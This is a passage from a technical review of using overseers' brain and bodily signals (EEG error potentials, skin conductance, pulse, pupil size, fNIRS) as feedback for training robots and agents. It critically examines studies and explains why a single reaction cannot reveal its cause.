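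The researchers trained a decoder for each person on movements straight towards the target and movements at least 135 degrees off. Sixteen of the participants then took part in a live test. The cursor started by moving at random, and after each movement the decoder classified the brain response as "correct" or "incorrect". The program made directions classified as correct more likely and the others less likely. The table gives the median number of movements needed to reach the target. The last column comes from a simulation in which every classification was right.

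| Grid | Random movement | Guided by EEG | Perfect feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 27 | 13 | 10 |
| 6 × 6 | 90 | 23 | 14 |

Feedback from the EEG closed 82 percent of the gap between random movement and perfect feedback on the small grid, and 88 percent on the large one, which the decoder had never been trained on. The process was slow, since 23 movements at three seconds each take more than a minute. Participants did not know they were influencing the cursor. They pressed keys to judge each movement, and although the program ignored the keys, preparing to press them may have affected the EEG.

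Weak readings can add up. Suppose each of the four corners is equally likely to be the target, and the decoder is right 70 percent of the time. *Tracing Pilots’ Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling* gives 65 to 95 percent as typical, so this is towards the lower end. The cursor moves right and the decoder reports an error, which makes the two left corners more likely. The cursor then moves down and the decoder reports another error, which makes the two top corners more likely. The probability of the top left corner has now risen from 25 to 49 percent. If the decoder then approves a move up and a move left, it rises to 71 percent, although no single reading distinguished that corner from all the others.

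The same approach can work for objects that a person looks at. The system in *Augmenting Human Performance with an XR Agent Learning from Online Behavior* (2026) uses each fixation to estimate how likely the object being looked at is to be a target. It then combines the estimates, giving more weight to fixations with a clean recording and high decoder confidence.

Adding up readings in this way works when they all concern the same unknown and the true answer is among the candidates. Zander's target stayed in place, and the program knew the direction of every movement. An occasional noise in the room would have produced some false readings, but they would have tended to cancel out because the noise was unrelated to the cursor's direction. In the stop-button case, the shout happened only once. If the program considers only the arm's movements and the objects in view as candidates, more readings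 may change how it ranks them but will not add the shout.

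## Skin conductance, pulse, pupil and blood-oxygen signals

When something startles a supervisor, she may sweat slightly, and the blood vessels in her fingers may narrow. A wristband or finger clip can record both changes, so they are easier to measure in a workplace than EEG signals. The sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, causes both changes and also widens the pupils and speeds up the heart. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) instead measures the oxygen in the blood at the front of the brain.

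Most of these signals take seconds to respond, whereas an EEG decoder can detect a reaction to an abrupt error within about 0.4 seconds. The table gives typical times, which vary with the person and the event.

| Signal | What changes | Delay after the event | How long it lasts | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance response | Sweat makes the skin conduct better | 1–3 s | Rises for a few seconds, fades over tens of seconds | Heat, stress, breathing, movement |
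| Pulse amplitude | Vessels in the fingers narrow, so each pulse wave is smaller | 2–5 s | 10–20 s | Cold hands, breathing, movement |
| Heart rate | The heart slows down or speeds up | Under 1 s to slow, several seconds to speed up | Seconds to tens of seconds | Breathing, posture, exertion |
| Pupil size | The pupil widens | 0.2–0.5 s, with a peak at 1–2 s | A few seconds | Light, direction of gaze, mental effort |
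| fNIRS | Active brain tissue receives more oxygen-rich blood | 5–7 s | 10–20 s | Mental workload, head movement, blood flow in the scalp |

### From a nerve signal to damp skin

To measure skin conductance, researchers apply a small constant voltage between two electrodes, usually on the fingers, and record how well the skin carries the current. The recording has a tonic level, which drifts slowly, and skin conductance responses, which are brief rises above that level. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness*, a review, associates the tonic level with sustained engagement and workload, and the brief responses with surprising events. A response can also come before a critical event if the person expects it.

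Benedek and Kaernbach (2010), in *Decomposition of skin conductance data by means of nonnegative deconvolution*, explain the delay in the skin conductance response. The signal to sweat starts deep in the brain and travels down the spinal cord, then through nerve fibres that carry it at only 0.5 to 2 metres per second. It takes about 1.1 seconds to reach the fingertips, and the sweat glands take about another 0.35 seconds to respond. Sweat then fills the ducts and seeps into the outer skin. If the pressure is high enough, the pores open, which adds a sharp peak to the response.

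Researchers usually attribute a skin conductance response to an event if the response begins one to three, or one to five, seconds after the event. A robot that chooses an action every 50 milliseconds takes 40 actions during the shorter window and 80 during the longer one, so a skin response alone cannot show which action the overseer reacted to.

### Separating responses that overlap

A skin response rises quickly but fades so slowly that the next one often starts on top of it. Benedek and Kaernbach treat the recording as a sum:

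conductance(t) = L(t) + Σ a_j b(t − t_j).

Here L is the tonic level, t_j is the time at which a burst of nerve activity takes effect, a_j is its size, and b is the standard shape of a response:

b(t) = e^(−t/τ₂) − e^(−t/τ₁).

The first term describes sweat slowly leaving the outer skin, and the second describes it seeping in. The best-fitting values averaged 0.46 seconds for τ₁ and 29.06 seconds for τ₂. With these values, a response peaks about 2 seconds after it begins and takes more than 20 seconds to lose half its height.

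The conventional method measures a response from the low point before it to its peak. Suppose the supervisor has a strong reaction and, four seconds later, one a tenth as large. The first response is still fading while the second rises, so this method underestimates the second by about 40 percent.

Deconvolution infers the times and sizes of the nerve bursts from the recorded curve. Ordinary deconvolution can produce bursts of negative size, which make no sense because a nerve either fires or stays silent. Benedek and Kaernbach's version allows only positive bursts and puts whatever does not fit the standard shape into a remainder, which they attribute to the opening of the pores.

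In a test of the deconvolution method, 48 students heard thirteen loud bursts of noise, 4 to 32 seconds apart. Among the 41 students whose data were analysed, deconvolution found a response to 87 percent of the noises, against 78 percent for the conventional method. It also placed the start of the response earlier, at 1.23 seconds instead of 1.57, and could separate responses as little as 0.69 seconds apart. The comparison counts only detections, so some of the extra responses may have been unrelated to the noise.

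Later methods estimate the rise and decay times separately for each person. *Skin Conductance as a Viable Alternative* tested one such method on simulated recordings, where the true bursts were known, and the method missed only bursts about as small as the noise. *Cognitive arousal-based measures quantify insights from self-ratings in response to sensory stimuli* reports a nearly perfect match between measured and reconstructed curves, which is weaker evidence because different sets of bursts can add up to almost the same curve. According to *Integrating Biosignals Measurement in Virtual Reality Environments for Anxiety Detection*, Benedek and Kaernbach's nonnegative method is hard to run in real time.

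Another approach starts from a list of events. *Time-series analysis for rapid event-related skin conductance responses* (Bach, Flandin and colleagues, 2009) estimates the size of the response to each kind of event, using a regression like the one for overlapping EEG responses. This works well in an experiment, where the computer logs every noise and picture, but in the stop-button case the shout would be missing from the list.

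Cleaning a skin-conductance signal does not necessarily make it more informative. In a virtual-reality balance task, *Artifact removal improves electrodermal waveforms but not downstream classification* (2026) found that removing disturbances made the curves look better but did not improve the classifier that used them.

### Weak responders and habituation

Benedek and Kaernbach left 7 of their 48 students out of the analysis because they responded to fewer than half of the noises. The researchers suggest these students may have habituated, meaning their responses shrank as the same noise kept recurring. Such losses are common. *Face and Voice as Social Stimuli Enhance Differential Physiological Responding* excluded two people whose skin did not respond, and *Empathic embarrassment towards non-human agents in virtual environments* lost the data of 7 of 24 people to noisy signals and technical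 faults.

Even in people who did respond, the nerve bursts that Benedek and Kaernbach recovered were smaller when the noises came 4 seconds apart than when they came 32 seconds apart. Deconvolution had already removed the overlap between responses, so the difference probably comes from the body. If a robot arm drops two parts in quick succession, the supervisor's skin may respond less to the second drop, even if she minds it just as much.

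An experimenter can exclude people whose skin conductance barely changes, but a learning program has to work with the supervisor it has. If the program treats a flat recording as approval, a supervisor whose skin never responds will appear to approve of everything. Playing a loud noise before the shift would show whether her skin responds at all, but not whether it will still respond after she has seen many parts dropped.

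### People watching automated cars

Most of the evidence on skin conductance during supervision comes from studies of cars. In *Risk Assessment by a Passenger of an Autonomous Vehicle Among Pedestrians*, Petit, Charron and Mars (2021) put 20 people in the driver's seat of a simulated self-driving car. The car steered around 32 pedestrians at 30 km/h while the participants used a slider to rate the risk of collision. The researchers varied how late the car began to swerve and how much room it left the pedestrians.

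There was no skin response in 46 percent of cases. Many of the manoeuvres were safe and may not have alarmed anyone, so this figure is not a miss rate. Responses were more likely when the car swerved late, two seconds before it would have hit the pedestrian. The slider ratings also reflected how closely the car passed, but the size of the skin response did not.

In a later experiment, reported in *Subjective risk and associated electrodermal activity of a self-driving car passenger*, Petit, Charron and Mars (2023) asked 27 people to monitor the car as pedestrians crossed its path. Across 32 crossings without a collision, the researchers varied seven features, including the speeds, the crossing angle and the safety margin. The participants' risk ratings predicted their skin responses better than any of the seven features did. This is encouraging if the aim is to record the overseer's judgement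 and not just the scene. But the participants gave their ratings by turning a dial, and that effort may have caused some of the skin responses.

In *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals*, Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues (2026) used the sensors on public roads. Four drivers supervised a car that steered and controlled its own speed while a wristband recorded their skin conductance, pulse, temperature and movement. Neural networks sorted the recordings into four levels of awareness. They were right 92.68 percent of the time when trained on the driver being tested and about 54 percent of the time when trained on the other three drivers. Guessing would be right about a quarter of the time.

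The higher figure is probably too high. The network classified 30-second windows that started three seconds apart, so neighbouring windows shared 27 seconds of recording. The researchers split the windows at random between training and testing, so almost every test window had near-copies in the training data. The wristband's motion sensor may also have raised the figure, because drivers had their hands on the wheel in only some scenarios. The 54 percent figure isn't affected by near-copies, but it comes from only four people. A 30-second window can show how alert a driver is, but it is too long to show when the driver reacted to one manoeuvre.

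Other researchers have used body signals to measure trust. *Exploring psychophysiological methods for human-robot collaboration in construction* (2025) describes a study that used skin conductance to gauge workers' trust in bricklaying drones that did or did not make errors. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) cites accuracies of 69 percent for inferring trust from skin conductance and 68 percent for inferring it from heart activity. Errors may affect trust, but trust builds up over many events, so these figures do not show how well the signals would identify a single error.

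### Strength without direction

Arousal is a state of alertness and readiness to act, and it can accompany alarm, delight or hard thinking. Only the sympathetic nerves control the sweat glands, and they can trigger sweating but not suppress it. A stronger reaction therefore produces more sweat whether the supervisor has just seen the arm drop a part or place one perfectly by a new route, and approval does not produce an opposite response.

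The shape of the response does not help much either. Bach and colleagues recorded 440 responses from 22 people to loud noises and unpleasant pictures. Fitting a separate average shape to each kind of event, instead of one shape for both, reduced the unexplained variation by only 1.6 percent. The noises and pictures thus produced responses of nearly the same shape, but both were unpleasant, so the experiment did not compare good events with bad ones.

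The tonic level is just as ambiguous. In *ELI*, a study of automated driving, it rose when a conversational assistant accompanied the driver and fell when the car issued only plain requests to take over. The rise could mean that the assistant kept drivers engaged or put them under strain. A program that turned every skin response into a reward of −1 would be accurate only if the overseer reacted to bad events alone.

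### Pulse and heart rate

An optical sensor on the finger shines light into the skin and measures how the volume of blood changes with each heartbeat. When a person is afraid, the sympathetic nerves narrow the vessels in the hands and feet, which leaves more blood for the muscles and vital organs and makes the pulse waves in the finger smaller. These nerves run close to the ones that control sweating and respond to many of the same events. Recording pulse amplitude as well as skin conductance therefore helps more when an electrode comes loose than when something other than the agent causes the reaction.

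Heart rate is harder to interpret because two sets of nerves control it. The vagus nerve can slow the heart within a beat, while the sympathetic nerves speed it up over several seconds. When someone notices something unexpected, their heart may slow briefly and then speed up, and a ten-second average could hide both changes. *Multimodal characterization of male drivers' affect-relevant and workload-related responses* notes that heart rate also varies with traffic and alertness, and often rises sharply when drivers enter a tunnel and the view suddenly changes.

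### A reward learned from four drivers

An early attempt to train an agent on such signals avoided their delay by predicting them. McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, recorded the pulse of four people with a sensor on one finger while each drove a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes. They trained a neural network to predict the pulse amplitude from the view ahead. The network predicted small pulse waves, a sign of stress, when the car was close to a wall or turning in a tight space.

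A second program then learned to drive, using the reward

r̂ = λr + (1 − λ)r̃,

where r is the task reward (for speed, distance or reaching a goal), r̃ is the predicted pulse amplitude, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose r is the speed on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is 0.25. Driving at 0.8 beside a wall, with a predicted amplitude of 0.3, earns 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.425. Driving at 0.4 in the open, with a predicted amplitude of 0.8, earns 0.7. The program therefore has a reason to slow down near walls before it has ever hit one.

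In all three tasks, programs with a mixed reward learned faster and drove longer before crashing than programs with the task reward alone. When λ was very low, the car stayed safe by barely moving. To test whether the network had simply learned to measure the distance to the wall, McDuff and Kapoor replaced its output with a reward based on the exact distance. The program did worse, so the network had probably learned something more.

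It is less clear how well the network predicted the pulse. Its error was much lower than that of random guesses, but always predicting the driver's average amplitude would have been a harder test. For the main results, McDuff and Kapoor used the network trained on the driver whose pulse it predicted worst, and they report similar results with networks trained on the other drivers.

The four people were driving rather than overseeing, and the crashes were their own, so their pulse may have responded more strongly than a spectator's would. The program learned from predictions of how a driver's body would respond to a view, and never received a human reaction to anything it did. The predictions provide an immediate reward at every step, but the program cannot learn from a new objection, such as an overseer's alarm at a manoeuvre that none of the four drivers tried. The formula also treats all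 arousal as bad, which is reasonable in a maze full of walls but less so when a supervisor might be pleasantly surprised.

*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) later applied the same design to brain signals. A network predicts an EEG response from images of the road, and the prediction forms part of the reward for a driving program.

### Pupil size

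One muscle in the iris widens the pupil and another narrows it. Surprise, arousal and mental effort all widen the pupil, usually within half a second, so it responds to arousal faster than the other signals in this section. But light affects the pupil much more than arousal does. If the supervisor looks from a dark gripper to a white tray, her pupils will narrow even if what she sees there alarms her. To correct for this, a program would need to know how bright each part of the scene was and where she was looking.

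Researchers often use the pupil to measure effort over a whole task. *Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Contact-Rich Physical Human-Robot Interaction Under Varying Environmental Conditions* (2026), a study of 12 people working with a robot, used a pupil index to measure cognitive workload and the tonic skin conductance level to measure bodily arousal. Averages over a whole trial can show which conditions were demanding, but not when a person noticed an error.

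A camera that records the pupil can also record blinks. In *Passenger physiology in self-driving vehicles during unexpected events*, people rode in a real self-driving car on a closed track, where dummies of deer and people appeared in its path. The passengers blinked less often during these events. However, blink rate takes several seconds to measure, so it is a slower signal than pupil size.

### Blood oxygen at the front of the brain

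An fNIRS headband shines near-infrared light through the forehead and measures how much comes back. Blood absorbs the light differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, so measurements at two wavelengths can separate oxygen-rich from oxygen-poor blood. Active brain tissue receives extra blood only after a delay, so fNIRS is slower than EEG, but it is less affected by movement and shows more clearly where the activity occurred.

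Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recorded blood-oxygen signals from 25 people as they watched or controlled simulated agents. There were three agents: a robot arm that moved a block, a lunar lander and a bird that flew between pipes. When people watched, the agent began well and sometimes switched to poor actions for the rest of the attempt. The researchers cut the recordings into windows of 5 to 7 seconds, to match the signal's delay, and trained classifiers to predict how well the agent was doing.

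They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the true positive rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The average score was 67 percent for two classes (good or poor performance) and 46 percent for three (good, poor or worst possible). Chance would give 50 and 33 percent. For people whose data was not in the training set, the scores were close to chance, at 44 to 54 percent for two classes and 26 to 33 percent for three. Adding a fifth of the new person's data to the training set raised the scores to 52 to 57 percent for two classes and 35 to 51 percent for three.

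*Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of the experiment, reported higher scores of 76.7 and 72.2 percent. It listed uneven class sizes as a limitation. The later analysis balanced the classes, which may explain some of the drop.

The agent's failures also lasted much longer than a single wrong movement, which suits a slow signal. A robot that slips once and recovers within a second might produce no usable response. Some participants found it boring to watch the lander and the bird, so the signal may have been weak because they had stopped following the agent closely.

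The 2025 work classified the signal but did not train an agent on it. The same group did so in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, July 2026). They trained a simulated robot arm on recorded attempts and the fNIRS data of 21 people who had watched or steered it. They used the decoder's output to change the robot's reward, the order in which it replayed past attempts, or its Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from taking an action in a given state. Changing the Q-values improved learning most, changing the replay order helped a little, and changing the reward made almost no difference.

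When the researchers corrupted the decoder's output, the improvement shrank, so the output mattered. It is less certain that the brain signal mattered as much. The decoders learned from labels that compared the robot's actions with those of near-optimal policies, not from people's opinions of the robot. The researchers trained them on all the available participants' data, apparently including recordings that the decoders later scored, so some of the benefit may have come from memorised labels. Testing the decoders on recordings from people excluded from training would settle this, but the near-chance scores for new people in the earlier work suggest that the test would be hard to pass.

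### Pairing a slow signal with EEG

Santaniello, Brower and colleagues propose using fNIRS together with EEG. The simplest benefit of such a pairing is that EEG can time a reaction, while a slower signal helps confirm that it occurred. Skin conductance is a convenient example of a slower signal. Suppose 1 percent of trials contain an error, an EEG alarm multiplies the odds of an error by 5.3, as in the robot-arm experiment, and a skin response follows 54 percent of errors. If the supervisor has three unrelated skin responses a minute, the chance that one begins in any four-second window is about 18 percent. A skin response then multiplies the odds of an error by 0.54 / 0.18, or 3.

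An EEG alarm alone would be right 5 percent of the time, and an alarm followed by a skin response about 14 percent of the time. But only 38 percent of errors would produce both signals. As with readings from several overseers, the calculation assumes the two signals' mistakes are independent, but a slammed door could set off both.

The size of the skin response might indicate how serious an error is, which the EEG alarm does not. If the supervisor's skin responds strongly when the agent swerves towards a person and hardly at all to a crooked part, a program could give the swerve more weight. The program would have to allow for habituation and for responses being smaller when they come close together, and it would still need another source to determine whether the reaction was good or bad.

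A slow signal may be most useful for judging whether the overseer is too busy to react. Researchers already use fNIRS to track mental workload, and because workload changes over minutes, a delay of several seconds matters little.

In the stop-button case, the shout would probably affect both EEG and skin conductance. If it came at 13.2 seconds, the skin response would begin at about 14.5, after she had pressed the button at 14.2. Her decision to press, at around 13.7, might cause another response at about 15.0. These responses would start about half a second apart, too close for Benedek and Kaernbach's method to separate.

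## Why a reaction does not name its cause

The supervisor in the stop-button case reacted to a shout, but a visible fault in the arm's movement might have produced much the same brain response. The case against reading the cause from a single brain response has four steps:

1. Different causes produce similar brain responses.
2. A decoder trained on one kind of error often works on another, so it must rely on features that the responses share.
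3. The decoder's output is one number for each moment.
4. Therefore, a single reading cannot identify the cause.

A reading helps to choose between two causes, A and B, only if it is more probable under one than under the other:

odds of A over B after the reading = odds before × P(reading | A) / P(reading | B).

If A and B always produce the same readings, the last factor is 1 and the odds do not change. Real responses to different causes are similar but not identical, so the factor can differ from 1. The further it is from 1, the more the odds change.

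### Surprising sounds and surprising sights

The closest laboratory match to the shout and the visible fault is an experiment in *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities* (Wessel and Huber, 2019). Fifty-five people saw a green circle and heard a tone, and half a second later had to respond to an arrow. Birdsong replaced the tone in 10 percent of trials, and a different shape in a different colour replaced the circle in another 10 percent.

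Both kinds of surprise produced a P3 at the front and centre of the scalp, 300 to 350 ms after the cue. The same people did a task in which they sometimes had to withhold a key press after a stop signal. Those with a larger P3 after the stop signal tended to have a larger P3 after surprising sounds and sights (a correlation of 0.35 in both cases). Wessel and Huber conclude that both kinds of surprise trigger a common mechanism for halting whatever a person is doing.

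The experiment also found that the P3 was larger after sounds than after sights. The brain seemed to keep separate expectations for each sense, so a surprising sound did not make the next surprising sight less surprising. Still, the size of a single P3 is a poor guide to its cause, because a very surprising sight could produce as large a P3 as a mildly surprising sound. None of the cues was an error, so the experiment is better evidence that responses to surprise are similar than that responses to error are.

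Reactions to other people's mistakes are also similar across tasks. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* reports a dip about 230 to 250 ms after the observed person either chooses the wrong arrow or loses a gamble. The dip comes earlier, at 135 to 150 ms, when the person responds to a signal they should have ignored.

### Errors that decoders can tell apart

Some errors do produce distinguishable responses. In *Error-related potentials during continuous feedback* (Spüler and Niethammer, 2015), ten people steered a cursor with a thumbstick to avoid falling blocks. Every 5 to 8 seconds, the cursor veered off course for two seconds (an execution error). Sometimes the player hit a block (an outcome error). Given equal numbers of both, a decoder using brain signals told them apart 75.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Decoders that used only eye movements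 or thumbstick positions were right about 56 and 55 percent of the time, so movement explains little of the result.

However, the two errors also differed in several other ways. Players could see a collision coming, which may be why the response to it starts so early, but they could not foresee the cursor veering off. A collision was also the player's own failure, while the veering was the machine's. The pictures on the screen were different too. Any of these differences could have helped the decoder.

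The decoder also received epochs cut at the exact moment of the error. The main positive peak came about 100 ms earlier after a collision than after a change of course. A decoder that did not know when the event began could therefore mistake a collision for a change of course that had started 100 ms sooner. It would still have some information to tell them apart, because the response to a collision also includes slower waves. A decoder that used only the strength of the different rhythms, not the shape of the wave over time, was right 70.6 percent of the time.

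Spüler and Niethammer also tried to read how serious an error was. The cursor veered by 45, 90 or 180 degrees, but decoders that compared these angles were right only 47.1 to 50.5 percent of the time, no better than guessing. The players may have found all three equally bad.

Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez (2010), in *Robot Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based reward signals*, reported more success, classifying different levels of error from single responses. Wirth, Dockree, Harty and colleagues (2019), in *Towards error categorisation in BCI*, describe such an experiment by Iturrate's group. People watched a virtual robot arm that should have chosen a particular basket but sometimes chose one that was one or two places to the left or right. Their brain responses differed between small and large errors, and between left and right errors. But these errors also looked different from one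 another, so the decoder could have used the response to the picture as well as the response to the mistake.

Wirth and colleagues tried to remove such clues from two experiments, so their results are harder to attribute to something other than the kind of error. In one, people clicked whenever a coloured dot appeared, unless it was blue or the same colour as the previous dot. Recognising a wrong click depends more on memory when the colour is repeated than when it is blue. In the other, people watched a virtual claw that was supposed to move along a row of circles and grab the target. Sometimes it moved further away from the target, and sometimes it reached the target and then stepped off it. Both mistakes were a single step, equally often to the left and to the right. Decoders identified the kind of error correctly 65.2 percent of the time in the dot task (25 people) and 65.6 percent in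 the claw task (14 people), with statistically significant results for most participants.

Wirth, Toth and Arvaneh (2020), in *Four-Way Classification of EEG Responses To Virtual Robot Navigation*, reused the claw recordings and reported an average of about 46 moves away from the target and 22 steps off it per person. A decoder that always guessed "further away" would be right 67 percent of the time. If the 65.6 percent counts every move equally, 50 percent is the wrong baseline for it, and the significance tests are better evidence that the decoder had learned something.

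The classifier may have learned to recognise the rarer mistake, which was stepping off the target. The later positivity was larger after these steps, as it generally is after rare events. However, the claw stepped off in 33 percent of its moves from the target and moved away in only 20 percent of its moves from elsewhere, so stepping off was the less surprising mistake in its own context.

Different causes can therefore leave different traces in the brain's response, even when the events look much alike, but the traces are weak. If a decoder is right 65 percent of the time for both kinds of error, one reading multiplies the odds of the kind it indicates by 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.9. Starting from even odds, an observer would need five independent readings that agree to be 95 percent sure of the kind of error. At 75.5 percent accuracy, three would be enough. An error that a robot repeats can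 supply those readings, but the shout can't because it happened only once.

### Decoders that work on several kinds of error

Realistic applications may not produce enough errors to train a decoder, so researchers have reason to train it on one kind of error and use it on another. *Classifier Transferability in the Detection of Error Related Potentials* examined transfer from errors that people observe to errors in their own interaction with a machine. A follow-up, *Choice of training data for classifier transfer in error related potentials* (2015), found that signal characteristics can guide the choice of training data, which suggests that some kinds of error substitute for each other better than others.

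The decoder that Omedes and colleagues trained on sudden errors also detected reactions to gradual errors, and researchers have transferred decoders between video games.

If a decoder detected two kinds of error equally well, its alarms would not help to tell them apart. If it caught 70 percent of one kind and 50 percent of the other, an alarm would multiply the odds of the first kind relative to the second by 1.4. A decoder that transfers imperfectly from one kind of error to another therefore gives a little information about the cause when it raises an alarm.

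Successful transfer does not prove that the brain responds identically to both errors. Researchers train these decoders to separate errors from correct actions, so the training does not select for features that distinguish one error from another. The recording may therefore contain more information about the cause than the decoder's output does.

### From one number to four

A decoder can lose this information when it combines features into one number. Suppose it adds the size of an early dip to the size of a later rise, then subtracts 3. A visible fault produces a dip of 3 and a rise of 1, and a shout produces a dip of 1 and a rise of 3. Both totals are 1, so the usual formula gives both recordings the same probability, 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 73 percent.

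Researchers can keep more than one number from a reaction. Wirth and colleagues built a decoder with four possible outputs for the claw task and a similar cursor task. It first classified each move as correct or wrong, then divided correct moves into those that approached the target and those that reached it, and wrong moves into those that went further away and those that stepped off the target. It chose the right category 44.3 percent of the time for the 8 people in the cursor task and 36.0 percent for the 14 in the claw task, compared with 25 percent expected from random guessing.

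Even approval seems to come in different kinds. In *You Have Reached Your Destination* (Wirth, Toth and Arvaneh, 2020), decoders distinguished moves that approached the target from moves that reached it with 66.5 percent accuracy in one task and 68.0 percent in another. Earlier studies had distinguished correct moves from wrong ones only slightly more accurately.

These distinctions help when the machine has not been given the target. If the decoder detects a step off the target, the previous position must have been the target, which a plain "wrong" would not reveal.

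EEG may also show how far off a movement is. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* cites a study that decoded the size of a position error from earlier recordings, but says nobody has yet established whether this would work for live corrections. The researchers in that study had moved two electrodes close to visual brain areas, so the decoder may have picked up what people saw rather than how they judged it, and a robot's log usually contains the position already.

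Most current decoders give only one number, but a decoder can give more. A limit that is harder to overcome is that every category in these decoders stands for something the experimenters staged many times. If the supervisor reacted to a shout, a four-way decoder would have to assign the reaction to one of the claw's four kinds of move, because it has no category for a shout.

### Many reactions and a short list of goals

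Zander and colleagues had to train a decoder for each person before they could combine many weak readings to find a target. Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015) did without that training in *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*.

Eight people watched a program move a cursor on a grid of 25 cells. They knew which cell was the goal, but the program had no access to this information. Every 3 to 3.5 seconds, the cursor moved one cell or signalled that it had reached the goal, and the participants silently judged the action.

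With a trained decoder, the update is simple. For each possible goal, the program calculates how probable the recorded epoch e would be if that were the true goal:

p(e | goal) = p(e | correct) × P(correct | goal) + p(e | wrong) × P(wrong | goal).

P(correct | goal) is the probability that the action was correct, given that goal. The program multiplies its previous probability for each goal by this number, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the cursor moves left, and the epoch that follows is twice as typical of wrong moves as of correct ones. The probability of each goal to the right then doubles relative to that of each goal to the left.

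Without a trained decoder, the program cannot identify this person's "wrong" epochs. Iturrate and colleagues solved this by training a separate decoder for each of the 25 possible goals. If the goal were the top left cell, all the moves towards that cell would have been correct and all the others wrong. The program labels the epochs accordingly, trains a decoder on all but one, and checks how well it predicts the one left out. The prediction works for the true goal, because the "wrong" epochs resemble each other, but is poor for a false goal, because the labels mix real approvals with real objections.

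Goals in opposite corners are hard to tell apart, because swapping one for the other turns nearly every "correct" label into "wrong" and leaves the labels just as consistent. The researchers distinguished them using the "goal reached" signal and the higher average power of error epochs.

In 500 actions, people reached an average of 6.88 correct goals and 1.50 incorrect ones. The first goal took 165 steps, or about nine minutes without breaks. Later goals took 60 each, because the program kept what it had learned about the person's brain signals. Results varied widely. One person reached 16 correct goals and 2 incorrect ones, and another reached 2 of each.

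The researchers also simulated the standard approach, which has a separate training phase, on the same recordings. It reached fewer correct goals (3.97) but hardly any incorrect ones (0.10). Skipping the training phase saved time but made the system less reliable, since 18 percent of the goals it reached were wrong. But picking a cell at random would have been wrong 96 percent of the time, so the reactions did carry information about the goal.

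### When the true reason is not on the list

As in Zander's experiment, the method works only if the true goal is among the candidates and stays the same. It also assumes that the person judges every move against the best route to the goal, and that their brain responds consistently. Iturrate and colleagues warn that a change of goal could greatly lengthen the search and spoil the labels the decoder learns from.

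An overseer can react for reasons outside the program's list of 25. If the program gives a reason zero probability at the start, no evidence can raise it, because zero times any number is zero. The probabilities of the listed reasons still add up to 1, so one of them can look almost certain even if the real reason is not on the list.

Suppose the supervisor keeps reacting to noises from the next room, but the program compares only two explanations, the blue crate and the speed of the arm. By coincidence, the crate fits her reactions slightly better, by an average factor of 1.2 per reaction. After 20 reactions, the odds in favour of the crate are 1.2²⁰, or about 38 to 1, so the program assigns a 97 percent probability to the wrong explanation.

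The stopping rule in the grid experiment would not catch this mistake. It compared the goals on the list with each other and selected one when it was far enough ahead of all the rest, so it could select a goal that was a poor explanation if the other goals were even worse.

A partial remedy is to add a candidate explanation in which the reactions have nothing to do with the agent. If neither the crate nor the speed predicts her reactions better than this explanation does, the program should adopt neither. The remedy fails when the hidden cause and a visible feature occur together. If the noise comes from a colleague who brings in the crate, the crate will predict her reactions even though the noise causes them.

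### The same event and different observers

Whether an event such as a wrong move or a shout provokes a reaction depends partly on what the observer wants and believes.

In *When decisions of others matter to me* (Marco-Pallarés, Krämer and colleagues, 2010), gamblers bet 5 or 25 cents while an observer sat beside them. One group of observers had nothing at stake, a second won and lost along with the gambler, and a third lost whenever the gambler won. When the gambler lost, observers in the first two groups showed the feedback-related negativity, a dip in the brain's electrical activity that usually follows bad news, although in the second group the difference was clear only for the larger bets. In the third group, the dip followed the gambler's wins.

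Across the three groups, the same win by the gambler produced opposite brain responses, depending on who stood to gain. A supervisor who has bet a colleague that the arm will fail might likewise respond to its successes as if they were errors.

Self-interest alone may not determine whether the dip appears. Marco-Pallarés and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Fukushima and Hiraki in which women, but not men, showed the dip when their opponent lost, even though they themselves gained. The researchers attributed this to empathy. The later experiment did not reproduce the result, and another study found no difference between watching a friend and watching a stranger lose.

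Reactions also depend on personal taste. In *Inferring individual evaluation criteria for reaching trajectories with obstacle avoidance* (Iwane, Billard and Millán, 2023), 17 people watched a robot arm move past a wine glass. They held a joystick to keep the arm moving and let go if it seemed to be getting too close to the glass. The passes varied in how much room the arm left and how early it began to turn away. Everyone accepted wide detours and rejected very close passes, but in between, some people let the arm continue where others stopped it.

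The researchers then used a decoder's output to model which paths each person objected to. Models fitted to a person's own brain responses predicted their objections with 89.9 percent accuracy, compared with 88.1 percent for models fitted to other people's. The difference was statistically significant but small, so most of what the models captured was common to everyone.

Even this small difference may not come entirely from the brain's response to an error. The error epochs were centred on the moment the person let go of the joystick, and people did not let go in correct trials. The decoder could have picked up the brain activity behind that hand movement, which would follow personal taste as closely as a response to an error would.

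The wine glass experiment also shows how easily one can infer the wrong cause from a log. The length of the arm's path predicted the decoder's output better than the arm's distance from the glass did (76.2 against 72.7 percent). Short paths passed close to the glass, so path length and distance were correlated. People presumably objected to the danger, but a program that selected the best single predictor would identify short paths as the cause of their reaction.

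An overseer can react to an error that never happens. *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators* reports that error-related potentials also occur when people expect a robot's path to go wrong. If the overseer stops the arm before it does anything wrong, the cause of her reaction is her prediction, and the log will contain only the harmless movement that prompted that prediction.

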